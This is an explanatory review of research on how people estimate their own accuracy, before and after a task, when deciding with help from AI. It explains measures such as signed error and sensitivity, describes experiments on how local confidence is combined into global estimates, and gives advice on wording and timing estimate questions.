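# How well people judge their own accuracy when they decide with AI: estimates made before and after the task

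## What people are asked to estimate

Many people now make decisions with help from AI, for example by asking a chatbot a question and reading its reply before settling on an answer. To study how well people judge their own accuracy with this help, researchers ask them for an overall estimate of their results, such as "15 of 20 correct", and compare it with their real score. What the comparison means depends on what people were asked to estimate and how they received the AI's advice.

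A hypothetical participant answers 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions and can use a chatbot. Before she starts, she expects to get 16 right. After the last question, but before learning her score, she estimates 17. Her actual score is 13. These numbers are close to the averages that Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* for 246 people who answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT.

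Both of her guesses rely on metacognition, which Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, define as the capacity to reflect on, evaluate and control mental processes such as deciding, remembering and perceiving. Each guess is a *global estimate*, a judgement of her accuracy over the whole set of questions. If she had stopped after question 7 to rate how likely that answer was to be correct, she would have been rating her *local confidence*. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, explain that local confidence applies at or around the moment of a particular decision, whereas a global estimate combines many decisions. A 20-question session can therefore yield 20 local ratings but only two global estimates, one before and one after.

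Her guess of 16 is a *prospective estimate*, made before the tasks, and her guess of 17 is a *retrospective estimate*, made after the tasks but before she knows her score. In *Metacognition about the past and future* (2016), Fleming, Massoni and colleagues give the example of a student who predicts her exam result from how prepared she feels, then estimates her grade as she leaves the room. By then she has seen the questions and watched herself answer them.

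People can estimate their accuracy before or after a task, and in either case the estimate can cover a single trial (local) or several (global). In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (Otomo and Kawachi, 2026), 26 people looked for a target among faint striped patches and rated their confidence before and after single trials and before and after runs of five. Because a prospective judgement can be local ("how sure are you of getting the next one right?"), a paper that reports "prospective confidence" may not include a global estimate.

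The *signed error* is the estimate minus the score, so a positive number means overestimation and a negative one means underestimation. The woman's signed error was +3 before the task and +4 after it. The *absolute error* is the size of the signed error, ignoring its sign. Some researchers subtract the estimate from the score instead, so this report reverses the sign of their figures.

### Four things a question can be about

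Researchers can ask people who work with an AI to estimate four quantities. *Aided accuracy* is the share of tasks a person gets right when the AI's help is available. *Unaided accuracy* is the share the same person gets right, or would get right, without it. The third quantity is the AI's accuracy when it works alone. The fourth is the person's rank, which compares their performance with other people's rather than counting correct answers. Fernandes and colleagues asked about all four, and the mean answers after the task show how much these estimates can differ.

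| Quantity | Mean estimate after the task | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy with the AI | 16.50 of 20 | 12.98, the participants' mean score |
| Own accuracy without the AI | 11.61 of 20 | 9.45, from 3,543 other people who had no AI |
| The AI's accuracy alone | 17.74 of 20 | 13.65, the mean of 100 runs |
| Rank among participants | better than 69% | about 50%, the most a whole group can average |

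All four estimates tend to be too high. The figure for unaided accuracy comes from different people, so it can be used to compare averages but not to judge any one participant. The mean for the AI alone is less reliable than it looks, because some participants must have typed in numbers above 20. Its standard deviation of 8.65 is larger than answers between 0 and 20 could produce around that mean.

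An error in one estimate need not carry over to another. People's estimates of their scores with and without the AI imply a gain of 4.9 questions (16.50 minus 11.61), while the actual scores imply a gain of about 3.5. This overestimate of 1.4 is much smaller than the 3.5 by which they overestimated their aided score, because they also overestimated their unaided score and the two errors partly cancel. Someone who overestimates both scores by three questions still estimates the AI's benefit correctly. Conversely, a person may correctly estimate her aided score at 13 but badly overestimate her unaided score, putting it at 12 when she would get 9.

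Participants also correctly rated the AI alone as more accurate than themselves with the AI, though they misjudged how accurate each was. The AI alone scored slightly higher.

Misjudging one's score is also different from misjudging one's rank. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) calls the first error overestimation when a student thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three, and the second overplacement when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. If the woman with the chatbot believed that everybody else also scored about 17, she would place herself in the middle of the group, perhaps correctly, despite a signed error of +4 in her score estimate. *Skill and self-knowledge*, a study of people solving visual puzzles, therefore treats error about one's own rank as a separate measure.

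### Average error and sensitivity

Suppose two groups of four people have the same scores on a 20-question test but estimate them differently.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | | |
| Estimates in group A | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | +3 | 3 |
| Estimates in group B | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

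Everyone in group A overestimates their score by three questions, but the estimates still rank the four people correctly. In group B, the errors average zero, but the estimates don't help distinguish strong performers from weak ones. *Sensitivity* is how well judgements separate better performance from worse, whatever their average level, and only group A's estimates have it. Average absolute error doesn't show this difference, because it is 3 in both groups.

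One person's gap is even harder to interpret. Katyal and Fleming point out that someone who greatly overestimates her memory may have poor insight into it or may simply tend to give high ratings, and that a single discrepancy score cannot distinguish the two. Measuring sensitivity requires repeated judgements. With local confidence, one person can provide them, and researchers can check whether she was surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones. If each person gives only one global estimate, the judgements have to come from many people.

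In the experiment by Otomo and Kawachi, people with higher average confidence were more accurate in every condition. But an individual's ratings reliably followed changes in their performance only when the ratings came after the trials. Ratings were too low on average in every condition, including the one where they followed performance most closely.

Work with AI shows the same mixture. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners in five conditions, one of them without AI, predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average, they underestimated their scores by between 0.5 and 0.9 of a question. But when one correct and one incorrect answer from the same learner were compared, the learner was more confident in the correct one more often than chance, about 75% of the time without AI and 70% with AI alone. Neither measure differed reliably between conditions. The confidence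 comparison had to leave out learners who got everything right or everything wrong, which removed 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI.

Papers use the term "metacognitive accuracy" for two different measures. *How to measure metacognition* lists it as a synonym for sensitivity, while Fernandes and colleagues and *Designing Against Deskilling* use it for the gap between estimated and actual score. A reader who sees the term in an abstract has to check how it was calculated before comparing results.

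"Global metacognition" has two established uses. It can mean how well people's overall estimates match their performance. *Sociolinguistic Context Constrains Bilingual Advantages in Metacognition* uses it this way, measuring it as the correlation, across the people in a group, between how well they thought they had done and how well they did. The term can also mean how highly people rate themselves. In *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, McWilliams, Bibby and colleagues (2023) asked 304 adults to rate themselves against all other participants on a scale from 0 to 10. Older people rated themselves lower, though they performed as well as younger people. The "decrease" in the title therefore refers to lower self-ratings, not a loss of insight. *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task* likewise accepts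 questionnaires about general ability as measures of global metacognition.

The second use also appears in research on AI. Cau and Spano report better global metacognition among people who received AI advice after a first answer than among people with no AI, but they measure it as the percentage of answers people thought they had got right. People who received the advice gave higher estimates, but this measure doesn't show whether those estimates were more accurate. From here on, global metacognition means the match between overall estimates and performance.

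### How the advice reaches the person

In the simplest arrangement, called concurrent, one-stage or AI-first advice, the AI's recommendation appears with the question. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people decide faster and feel more confident when they work this way. Cau and Spano warn of anchoring, in which the person starts from the recommendation and never thinks the problem through. This arrangement also records only aided answers, so researchers studying estimates need another source for unaided accuracy.

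In many experiments, people answer a question, see the AI's recommendation, and may then revise their answer. This design comes from the judge-advisor system, a model from the psychology of advice-taking, and is now the most common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used it and four showed the advice at once (some did both). The first answers measure people's unaided accuracy on the same questions, though perhaps slightly underestimate it, since people who know that help is coming may not try as hard. Researchers disagree about how the design affects behaviour. *From Evidence to Decision* credits it with reducing acceptance of wrong recommendations, while Cau and Spano point to studies in which accuracy rose because people agreed more with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

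A person may also get advice only when she asks for it. Her aided score then mixes questions on which she consulted the AI with questions on which she did not, and the mixture differs from person to person. In the experiment reported in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), researchers told one group to rely on an assistant as much as possible. Some participants used it for many tasks and others rarely or never. Aided accuracy is therefore defined by the help available, not the help used. In the opening case, Fernandes and colleagues also let participants decide how much to consult ChatGPT, but required at least one message per question.

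Finally, a person can hand the task over. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, describes delegation as a decision to keep responsibility for a task or transfer it, which can mean anything from giving up all say to supervising the other party's work. If the woman passes on all 20 questions and never looks at the answers, her aided accuracy is the AI's accuracy, so she only has to estimate how accurate the AI is. If she supervises, she also has to judge how many of its mistakes she caught and how many correct answers she changed to wrong ones.

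### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's belief that the AI will help her do well. *Reliance* is what she does with its advice, such as adopting it or keeping her own answer. Researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but they can see reliance only in the answers people give during the task. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, the woman with the chatbot might expect its answer to be wrong but copy it anyway, because she cannot follow the question and has no better answer.

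The trust people report may still be connected to how often they switch to the AI's answer, but researchers can test this only if they measure the two separately. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), low trust means that users do not believe the AI can help them with the task. The hypothesis is that the trust people report after one problem is correlated with how often they switch to the AI's answer on the next.

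*Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Published rates do not all follow these definitions. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. A newer approach counts only cases in which switching from the first answer to the advice would turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

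The number of answer options also affects what an over-reliance rate measures. Cau and Spano calculate over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that ended in a wrong final answer. Their participants chose between two options, so a wrong answer after wrong advice was always the AI's answer. On a question with five options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer, pick a different wrong one, and still add to the over-reliance rate. When people see the advice immediately, there is no record of their first answer, so they may have copied a mistake that matches the AI's or may have made it anyway.

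## How people form an estimate of their overall accuracy

When the woman with the chatbot made her first estimate, she could rely only on her beliefs about how good she usually is at such questions, how hard the test would be and how much a chatbot would help. For her second estimate, she could also draw on her experience of working through the 20 questions and how sure she had felt of each answer. Most of what researchers know about how people turn such information into an overall estimate comes from laboratory tasks without AI, such as judging which of two circles contains more dots. These tasks let researchers control the difficulty and collect hundreds of answers from each person.

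### Beliefs before the first question

People differ in how well they expect to do before they start a task, and these differences need not match their ability. McWilliams and colleagues gave people aged 18 to 83 a memory task and a visual task, adjusting the difficulty throughout so that everyone got about 71% right. Beforehand, participants read only a short description, for example that they would decide whether a screen showed more red or more blue shapes. Older participants already rated themselves lower relative to the others, especially for memory (a standardised regression coefficient of −0.24, compared with −0.14 for the visual task).

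Older people did the tasks as well as younger people, and their *metacognitive efficiency* (sensitivity adjusted for how well a person does the task) was no lower. Their confidence therefore separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as younger people's did. But on average, they were less confident in single answers and rated themselves lower after the tasks. Because the study compared people of different ages at one time, it cannot show whether self-ratings fall as people grow older. The online study may also have attracted older people who are unusually comfortable with computers.

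Doing the tasks changed these beliefs only a little. Average ratings were about the same before and after, although people who managed harder items raised their ratings more than others did. In the visual task, people who later reached the harder levels had rated themselves lower beforehand, and this mismatch was about half as large afterwards. The program showed people their average accuracy after every 20 trials, so their later ratings were not based purely on their own impressions. But the program also kept everyone's accuracy near 71%, so this feedback gave them little information about how they compared with others.

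Researchers can also create such beliefs. Van Marcke, Braem and Desender (2025), in *Bidirectional Interactions between Local and Global Confidence*, trained 40 people on two visual tasks and falsely told them that they were among the best at one and among the worst at the other. The feedback had no detectable effect on accuracy or speed in the test that followed, but it changed people's confidence in single answers and the overall ratings they gave every ten trials. A belief that someone brings to a task can therefore affect their final estimate both directly and through their confidence in individual answers.

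### What a single answer adds

A 2016 experiment by Fleming and colleagues shows what people rely on when they judge an answer they have just given and what they rely on when they predict the next one. In each trial, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds and the participant chose the one with more dots. One circle always held 50 dots. The researchers set the number of dots in the other so that each person would get about 71% right, then kept the difference constant for 200 trials. After each answer, participants rated how likely it was to be correct, from 50% to 100%. Before every fifth trial, they also predicted their chance of getting that trial right. They received no feedback during these trials, and a payment rule rewarded them for stating their true beliefs. The researchers analysed 39 of the 47 participants because the other eight hardly varied their ratings.

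People's confidence after a trial depended mostly on that trial. It was higher when they had answered quickly, and about four percentage points higher when they had answered correctly. It also depended slightly on their previous confidence rating, but not on whether their earlier answers had been correct.

People's predictions of their accuracy depended on their previous prediction and on how confident they had felt over the preceding four trials, especially the latest two. Once the analysis accounted for confidence, it mattered little whether their answers on those trials had been correct.

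These predictions were no better than chance at separating the trials people would get right from the ones they would get wrong, while the ratings they gave after answering did separate them. This does not necessarily mean people predicted poorly, because every trial was equally hard. The best possible prediction was therefore the person's long-run accuracy, repeated every time, which would match their average perfectly but could not distinguish one trial from another.

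People's predictions were higher than their average accuracy, and so were their ratings after answering. People who overestimated more in their predictions also tended to overestimate more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. A person's general level of confidence therefore seems to be partly stable before and after answering. But this correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the differences between people, so an estimate made before a task is a poor substitute for one made after it. Each prediction in this experiment also concerned only the next trial, not the whole task.

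### Two rules for updating an expectation

Fleming and colleagues then compared two simple rules for how a prediction might change from trial to trial. In both, the person moves her old prediction part of the way towards something she has just experienced:

- Updating from outcomes: new prediction = old prediction + α × (outcome − old prediction)
- Updating from felt confidence: new prediction = old prediction + α × (confidence − old prediction)

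The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence is the rating the person gave after answering. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the prediction moves.

Suppose someone predicts a 75% chance of success, answers correctly but feels 60% sure, and has a learning rate of 0.2. If she updates from outcomes, her next prediction rises to 80%. If she updates from felt confidence, it falls to 72%. If she had answered incorrectly with the same confidence, updating from outcomes would have lowered her prediction to 60%, while updating from confidence would still have lowered it to 72%.

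The outcome rule and the confidence rule both fitted the data much better than a prediction that never changed. Their average learning rates were similar, at 0.20 for outcomes and 0.23 for felt confidence, but the confidence rule fitted better across the group. The probability that it describes more people than any alternative tested (its exceedance probability) was 0.98. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not have followed the outcome rule exactly, and its worse fit is not very surprising. People who see the correct answer after each question may well rely on that feedback.

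The confidence rule also gives recent trials the most weight. With a learning rate of 0.23, the last five trials determine about 73% of the current prediction, however many trials came before them. When all trials are equally hard, this wastes information, because early trials are as informative as recent ones. On a test of mixed difficulty, a run of easy questions at the end might leave people too optimistic. That is an extrapolation from dot-counting, but Van Marcke and colleagues also found that overall ratings depended more on recent confidence than on earlier confidence.

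Van Marcke and colleagues use a rule of the same form, but in their model a person's overall expectation also affects her confidence in each answer. If she believes the task is easy, she needs less evidence to feel sure of an answer. That confidence then raises her overall expectation, which makes her more confident in the next answer. Without feedback, overconfidence or underconfidence can therefore sustain itself, even with plenty of practice.

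### From single answers to an overall estimate

Estimating accuracy over a whole set of trials differs from predicting the next one. Rouault and colleagues studied how people form the broader estimate by mixing two dot-comparison tasks, marked by different colours, in each block of trials. Each task was either easy or difficult, and participants either were or were not told after each answer whether it was right. At the end of the block, they chose the task they thought they had done better at, and their bonus depended on their performance at the chosen task.

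In the first of three experiments, 29 people averaged 85% on the easy tasks and 67% on the difficult ones, with or without feedback. They chose the easy task more often even when neither task gave feedback, so they had some insight into their performance without it. But they also favoured tasks with feedback. When a block paired a difficult task that gave feedback with an easy one that did not, they chose the difficult task about 64% of the time, although they had done worse at it.

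Rouault and colleagues conclude that people underestimate themselves without feedback, meaning that they judge themselves lower than they do with feedback. Participants chose between two tasks, and their choices cannot show whether their estimates were below their real scores, so the finding does not establish a negative signed error. Participants may also have preferred tasks they knew more about, but in the first experiment they rated their ability on a scale as well, and those ratings were lower without feedback too.

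In the third experiment, 46 other people rated their confidence after each answer whenever the task gave no feedback. The difference in average confidence between two tasks predicted which one they chose at the end. Once the analysis included confidence, neither accuracy nor speed improved the prediction. Accuracy still mattered indirectly, since people felt surer when they were right (an average rating of 0.80, against 0.72 when they were wrong). Accuracy seems to have affected the overall judgement only to the extent that people noticed it. In line with this, people whose confidence better separated right from wrong answers were also better at picking the easier task.

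Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, asked for overall estimates on a sliding scale and got a similar result in samples of 230 and 278 people. Average confidence in a block predicted the estimate, and accuracy did not reliably improve the prediction. The researchers also varied the feedback by having an "auditor" check mostly correct answers in some blocks and mostly wrong ones in others. Estimates were much higher after blocks with mostly correct answers checked (a difference of 1.77 standard deviations in both experiments), although accuracy stayed the same. People can therefore badly misjudge their performance if they hear mainly about their successes or mainly about their failures.

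In both samples, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression raised their estimate of their overall accuracy less after moments of high confidence, though they responded normally to feedback. Katyal and colleagues suggest that this is how people can stay underconfident despite doing well.

How people estimate their overall accuracy also depends on the type of task. In *A hierarchy of metacognitive capacities* (Bavard, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025), people judged which of two categories of items they had done better on. In a visual task, only their confidence in individual answers predicted the choice. In a memory task, their actual accuracy also predicted it, independently but less strongly. Speed and difficulty did not improve the prediction in either task. People may combine their impressions in yet another way after answering law questions, but experiments with dots and shapes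 cannot show whether they do.

Averaging describes fairly well how people combine many impressions into one. In *Global visual confidence* (Lee, de Gardelle and Mamassian, 2021), 20 people judged the tilt of striped patches in two sets and then said which set they felt surer about. The sets contained one, two, four or eight patches. A model in which people average over all their decisions fitted better than models in which they go by only their most certain or only their least certain decision. It was the best of the three for 14 to 17 of the 20 people, depending on which cues the model included. People also chose better when the sets were larger, as averaging should produce. Later response times in a set influenced the choice more than earlier ones, but accuracy counted equally throughout.

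Rouault and colleagues found no such benefit from longer blocks when people had no feedback. Lee and colleagues point out that the two tasks in that study alternated at random, which may have made it harder to remember how each one had gone. A single uninterrupted test is closer to the conditions in which answering more questions did help.

People's estimates of their overall accuracy can differ from the average of their ratings of single decisions. In *From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions*, Cavalan, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2023) found more overconfidence in ratings of single decisions than in estimates for a whole series, and they ruled out calculation error as the cause. For example, a person might rate 20 answers at 85% on average, which implies 17 correct, but estimate a total of 15. Researchers who have collected only ratings of single decisions therefore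 cannot treat their average as an overall estimate. Cavalan and colleagues also found that people were more confident about sets of mixed difficulty than about uniform sets on which they did equally well. This bias began in the ratings of single decisions and carried over into the estimate for the set.

Katyal and Fleming extend the same idea beyond a single session. They propose that people combine local confidence over longer and longer periods to form increasingly stable beliefs about themselves. On this view, a person's expectations for a new test come partly from how sure they felt on earlier ones.

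### Comparing judgements before and after

The striped-patch experiment by Otomo and Kawachi collected the two kinds of judgement from the same people. Each of the 26 participants completed 600 trials over two days, and each display of six patches lasted a fifth of a second. On one day, they predicted their accuracy over the next five trials and rated each answer afterwards. On the other, they predicted their accuracy on each trial and rated runs of five afterwards. They gave all ratings on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 and received no feedback.

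The results are odds ratios. Each one is the factor by which the odds of a correct answer are multiplied when confidence is one standard deviation higher, so 1 means no relationship. The within-person figures compare each person's ratings with their own average, and the between-person figures compare people whose average ratings differ.

| Judgement | Within-person odds ratio (95% interval) | Between-person odds ratio (95% interval) |
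|---|---|---|
| Before, about the next five trials | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.15) | 1.21 (1.09 to 1.34) |
| Before, about the next trial | 1.08 (0.97 to 1.19) | 1.30 (1.17 to 1.44) |
| After, about the last five trials | 1.28 (1.19 to 1.38) | 1.38 (1.22 to 1.56) |
| After, about the last trial | 1.82 (1.68 to 1.96) | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.58) |

The researchers aimed for an accuracy of 71%. For someone who usually performs at that level, an odds ratio of 1.82 means she is right on about 82% of the trials after which she feels one standard deviation more confident than usual. When she feels that much more confident about the last five trials, she got 76% of them right. When she feels that much more confident before a run of five, she gets only about 72% right, and the interval is compatible with no difference.

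People had little chance of predicting their accuracy better, because they did not know what the next display would look like. Their predictions rose and fell with their recent confidence, much as in the experiment by Fleming and colleagues. But neither recent confidence nor recent accuracy reliably predicted how well they did next.

The between-person figures matter more for a study that collects one estimate per person. All four show a reliable relationship, but they are based on averages of many ratings, and people made most of the predictions after many trials of the same task. A single estimate made before the first question, without that practice, could be much less informative.

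Otomo and Kawachi found that people underestimated their accuracy in all four conditions. The underestimation was about five percentage points greater in estimates made before the trials than in those made after, and about five points greater for runs of five than for single trials. The second difference fits Cavalan and colleagues' finding that people are less confident about a series than about its parts.

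Why people underestimated themselves here but overestimated themselves in the experiment by Fleming and colleagues is harder to explain, since both used brief visual judgements of similar difficulty. One possible reason is the rating scale. Fleming and colleagues started theirs at 50%, the accuracy of pure guessing, whereas participants in the later study could enter 0%, 20% or 40%. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but the opposite results are a reason not to predict the direction of error in one task from its direction in another.

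The study had only 26 participants, mostly in their early twenties, so its between-person figures are imprecise. The within-person figures come from many more observations, but a result that does not differ reliably from zero does not prove that people have no foresight. Otomo and Kawachi also did not vary how much people knew before they made a prediction, so lack of information is a plausible but untested explanation for the weak predictions. The comparison between one trial and five is uneven, because a single answer has two possible scores and a run of five has six. A run of five is also much shorter than most tests, and people can judge it without remembering very far back.

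Seeing the items in advance may close some of the gap between prospective and retrospective judgements. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, 50 people looked at both sets of patches without answering and then chose the one on which they expected to do better. They picked the easier set about as well as the people who had already answered every item. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a participant who has read sample questions may give a more informed prospective estimate than one who has read only a description of the test.

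### Which cues change when an AI supplies the answer

In all these experiments, people judged answers they had produced themselves. When a chatbot supplies the answer, some of the cues they base their confidence on may no longer reflect how likely the answer is to be right.

In dot-comparison tasks, people feel more confident after answering quickly, and a quick answer is a reasonable sign that the decision was easy. With a chatbot, the time to an answer depends largely on how fast the system writes and how fast the person reads. People who still treat speed as a sign of accuracy may become too confident on hard questions that the chatbot answers as quickly as easy ones. This is an inference from experiments without AI. The effect on overall estimates might also be small, since Rouault and colleagues and Bavard and colleagues found that speed did not help explain these estimates once they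 accounted for how confident people had felt.

Fluency, the ease with which a person takes in or produces an answer, can be a poor guide to accuracy because a chatbot's reply can be equally well written whether it is right or wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a pattern in which instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people, especially novices, to check their work. This pattern concerns whether people accept an answer without checking it. Fluent replies could plausibly also make people overestimate their total score, but that is an inference beyond the review's account.

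*Designing Against Deskilling* compared the mental effort reported during the learning phase by learners with and without an AI, and did not find the expected change. The difference was 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 9 (95% interval −0.42 to 0.59), so a large drop in felt effort is unlikely in that task. But people might report the same effort overall while no longer working harder on the harder questions, and they would then lose a difference in effort that helps them judge which answers to doubt. The comparison also does not show whether people use effort at all when they estimate their score.

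Experiments on outside help in general come closer to testing how assistance affects self-judgement. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight of them, with 2,440 participants and tasks that included recalling facts. It found that people judged their performance more accurately when help arrived after a delay or when they had to actively choose it. Perhaps the delay let them notice how far they could get alone, which instant help would hide. To find out whether a chatbot's speed and fluency affect self-judgement in the same way, researchers would have to vary how quickly or smoothly it answers, keep its accuracy constant and compare people's estimates.

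## How to ask for the estimates

The wording of a question, its timing, its answer scale and any reward can each change people's estimates, even if their knowledge of their own performance stays the same. Some of these changes are as large as the errors researchers want to measure.

### What the question is about

Someone who has just answered 20 questions with a chatbot can understand "How many did you get right?" in more than one way. She may count all her final answers, or leave out the ones she copied. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), which covers the same 246 people and a second experiment, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by starting each question with "Using the AI", "Without AI use" or "On its own". Cau and Spano didn't mention AI in either of their questions. They asked beforehand about 20 practice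 trials without AI and afterwards about the main task, so for people who had AI in the main task, the difference between the two answers does not show how experience changed their estimate.

Mentioning the AI in the question can also make groups harder to compare. Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people whose question lacked the words "Using the AI", so the difference in wording may explain part of any difference between the groups' estimates. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking both groups about "your 20 final answers", as long as the instructions have already explained whether a chatbot is available.

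A question about how accurate the AI would be alone has to describe what the AI would be doing. Otherwise, some participants may imagine it answering each question once, while others imagine someone asking it to check its work. If many participants give the same estimate for themselves with the AI and for the AI alone, they may have confused the two questions. But someone who copies every AI answer should give the same estimate for both, so researchers need to check whether participants with matching estimates copied the AI's answers.

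The question "How many would you have solved without the AI?" is harder to score because it concerns answers the participants never gave. Researchers can randomly assign a control group to answer the same questions without AI, then compare the participants' average estimate with the control group's average score. This shows how far off people are on average, but not which people are wrong.

The two groups also have to stay comparable. In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people to work with AI and 250 to work without it, then excluded five from the first group and 43 from the second, mostly for finishing too quickly. If people who rush score worse, excluding them raises the unaided average and makes estimates of unaided accuracy look less inflated than they are.

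Alternatively, each participant can answer a second set of 20 questions without AI. This gives everyone an unaided score, but participants then have to estimate their unaided score on "20 other questions like these". The two sets must be equally hard, and researchers should vary which set comes with the AI. They should also vary which condition comes first, because people may learn from the chatbot or get tired. If people answer each question before they see the AI's advice, their first answers can provide the unaided score instead.

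### When to ask

Fernandes and colleagues asked for predictions before they introduced the task. This is sensible for studying the beliefs people bring with them, for example to find out whether they would choose to use an AI at all. But people who have not seen the task don't know how hard it is, and that alone can make their predictions far off.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. A third were easy, a third medium and a third hard, and participants did not know which kind was coming. Before the quizzes, they predicted a score of 5.36 on average. After each one, they estimated their score again before seeing the correct answers.

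| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Average estimate after the quiz | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Signed error after the quiz | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.79 |

A prediction of 5.36 is about 3.5 too low for an easy quiz and 4.7 too high for a hard one. Participants would therefore have seemed badly underconfident beforehand if the researchers had used only easy quizzes, and badly overconfident if they had used only hard ones.

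Showing participants sample questions first removes much of this problem, provided the samples are as hard as the real questions. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw them at random from the same pool. Researchers should not reveal the answers to the samples unless they want to study the effect of feedback.

People can also try the AI before they predict their score, which makes sense if the study is about users who already know the system. But a short trial can mislead them. If an AI gets 70% of the task's questions right, about a third of the people who try it on three questions will see no mistakes (0.7³ = 0.34). Researchers could show everyone the same trial with a typical share of mistakes, but this would partly create the expectation they want to measure.

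The retrospective estimate should come straight after the last question, before people see any correct answers or questions about how good the AI was. Even then, an earlier estimate can anchor the later one. Someone who wrote down 16 before the test may start from 16 when asked again and adjust too little.

The quiz experiment gives some idea of the size of this effect. Among people with the same score on equally hard quizzes, those who had predicted one point more estimated only 0.08 points more afterwards. This small difference need not come from anchoring on the stated number, because people may also hold on to an expectation that nobody asked them to state. Moore and Healy describe the estimate after a quiz as a weighted average:

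estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression of how the quiz went

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. With a weight of 0.2, someone who expected to get 5 out of 10 right will estimate 1.8 if her impression is that she got 1 right, and 8.2 if her impression is that she got 9 right. In this model, people overestimate their scores on unexpectedly hard tests and underestimate them on unexpectedly easy ones, even if their impressions are accurate on average.

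To measure how an early estimate affects a later one, researchers can ask a randomly chosen half of the participants for a prospective estimate and everyone for a retrospective one. If the two halves' average retrospective estimates differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from having asked the first question. The drawback is that only half the participants provide both estimates. Studies with many ratings per person can exclude the affected trials instead. Fleming and colleagues left out the confidence ratings on the 40 trials that people had just made a prediction about and analysed the other 160. A study that collects only a single overall estimate can't do this, so it needs separate groups. If many people give exactly the same number before and after, they may be anchoring on their first estimate, although some may simply have done as well as they expected.

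### Counts and percentages

A count such as "15 of 20" uses the same units as the score. A percentage lets people give estimates that fall between whole numbers of questions, but many will round to the nearest 10%, which equals two questions on a 20-question test. Estimates will then cluster at 80% and 90%, and few people will answer 85%, the equivalent of 17 correct.

Whichever scale researchers use, the answer field should reject impossible numbers. In the first ChatGPT experiment, some participants must have entered impossible estimates above 20 for the AI alone, perhaps because they typed percentages.

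Some studies use neither scale but average people's confidence in their individual answers, which Cavalan and colleagues found shows more overconfidence than an overall estimate does. The difference can be large enough to change the conclusion. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) had 80 students answer 350 two-option questions. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, of a kind that test writers often choose to be difficult or misleading. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, and the researchers had drawn the cities at random. Students rated their confidence from 50% to 100% after every answer and, after every 50 questions, estimated how many they had got right.

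| | General knowledge | Randomly drawn cities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Error in average confidence | +13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Error in the count | −1.2 of 50 (−2.4 points) | −9.2 of 50 (−18.5 points) |

The students' confidence ratings were too high for general knowledge and about right for cities. Their counts were 16 to 18 percentage points lower, which made them about right for general knowledge and too low for cities, so neither scale was more accurate for both kinds of question.

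Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the gap to the different information people use for each estimate. A student rating her confidence in an answer about two cities uses clues about the cities, such as whether each has a team in the top football league. When she estimates how many answers she got right, she thinks of how well she usually does on similar tests. Those tests often include trick questions, so she expects a lower total than her confidence in the single answers implies.

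In a second experiment with 97 people, the gap was smaller when people had fewer answers to count. It fell from 19 points for sets of 50 to 7 points for sets of two on general knowledge, and from 16 points to 3 on cities. After two questions, people can easily remember how sure they felt of each. The gap remained even though the researchers told participants that, for example, 70% of the answers they rated at 70% should be correct.

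About half of the participants in this experiment could give ratings from 0% to 100% instead of 50% to 100%. They hardly ever went below 50%, and they were about as overconfident as the other participants. This is evidence against the idea that the lower end of the rating scale explains why people underestimated themselves in Otomo and Kawachi's striped-patch experiment, though the scale in that experiment also had coarser steps.

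The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who debated Gigerenzer about such biases in 1996, accepted that the two measures differ. In a passage Collins quotes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, they credit an earlier researcher, May, with first reporting that people's average confidence in their answers is generally too high and their estimates of how many they got right are generally too low. They disagree with Gigerenzer about what the difference means. He argues that the probability of a single answer being right differs from the frequency of right answers, so a mismatch between them need not be an error.

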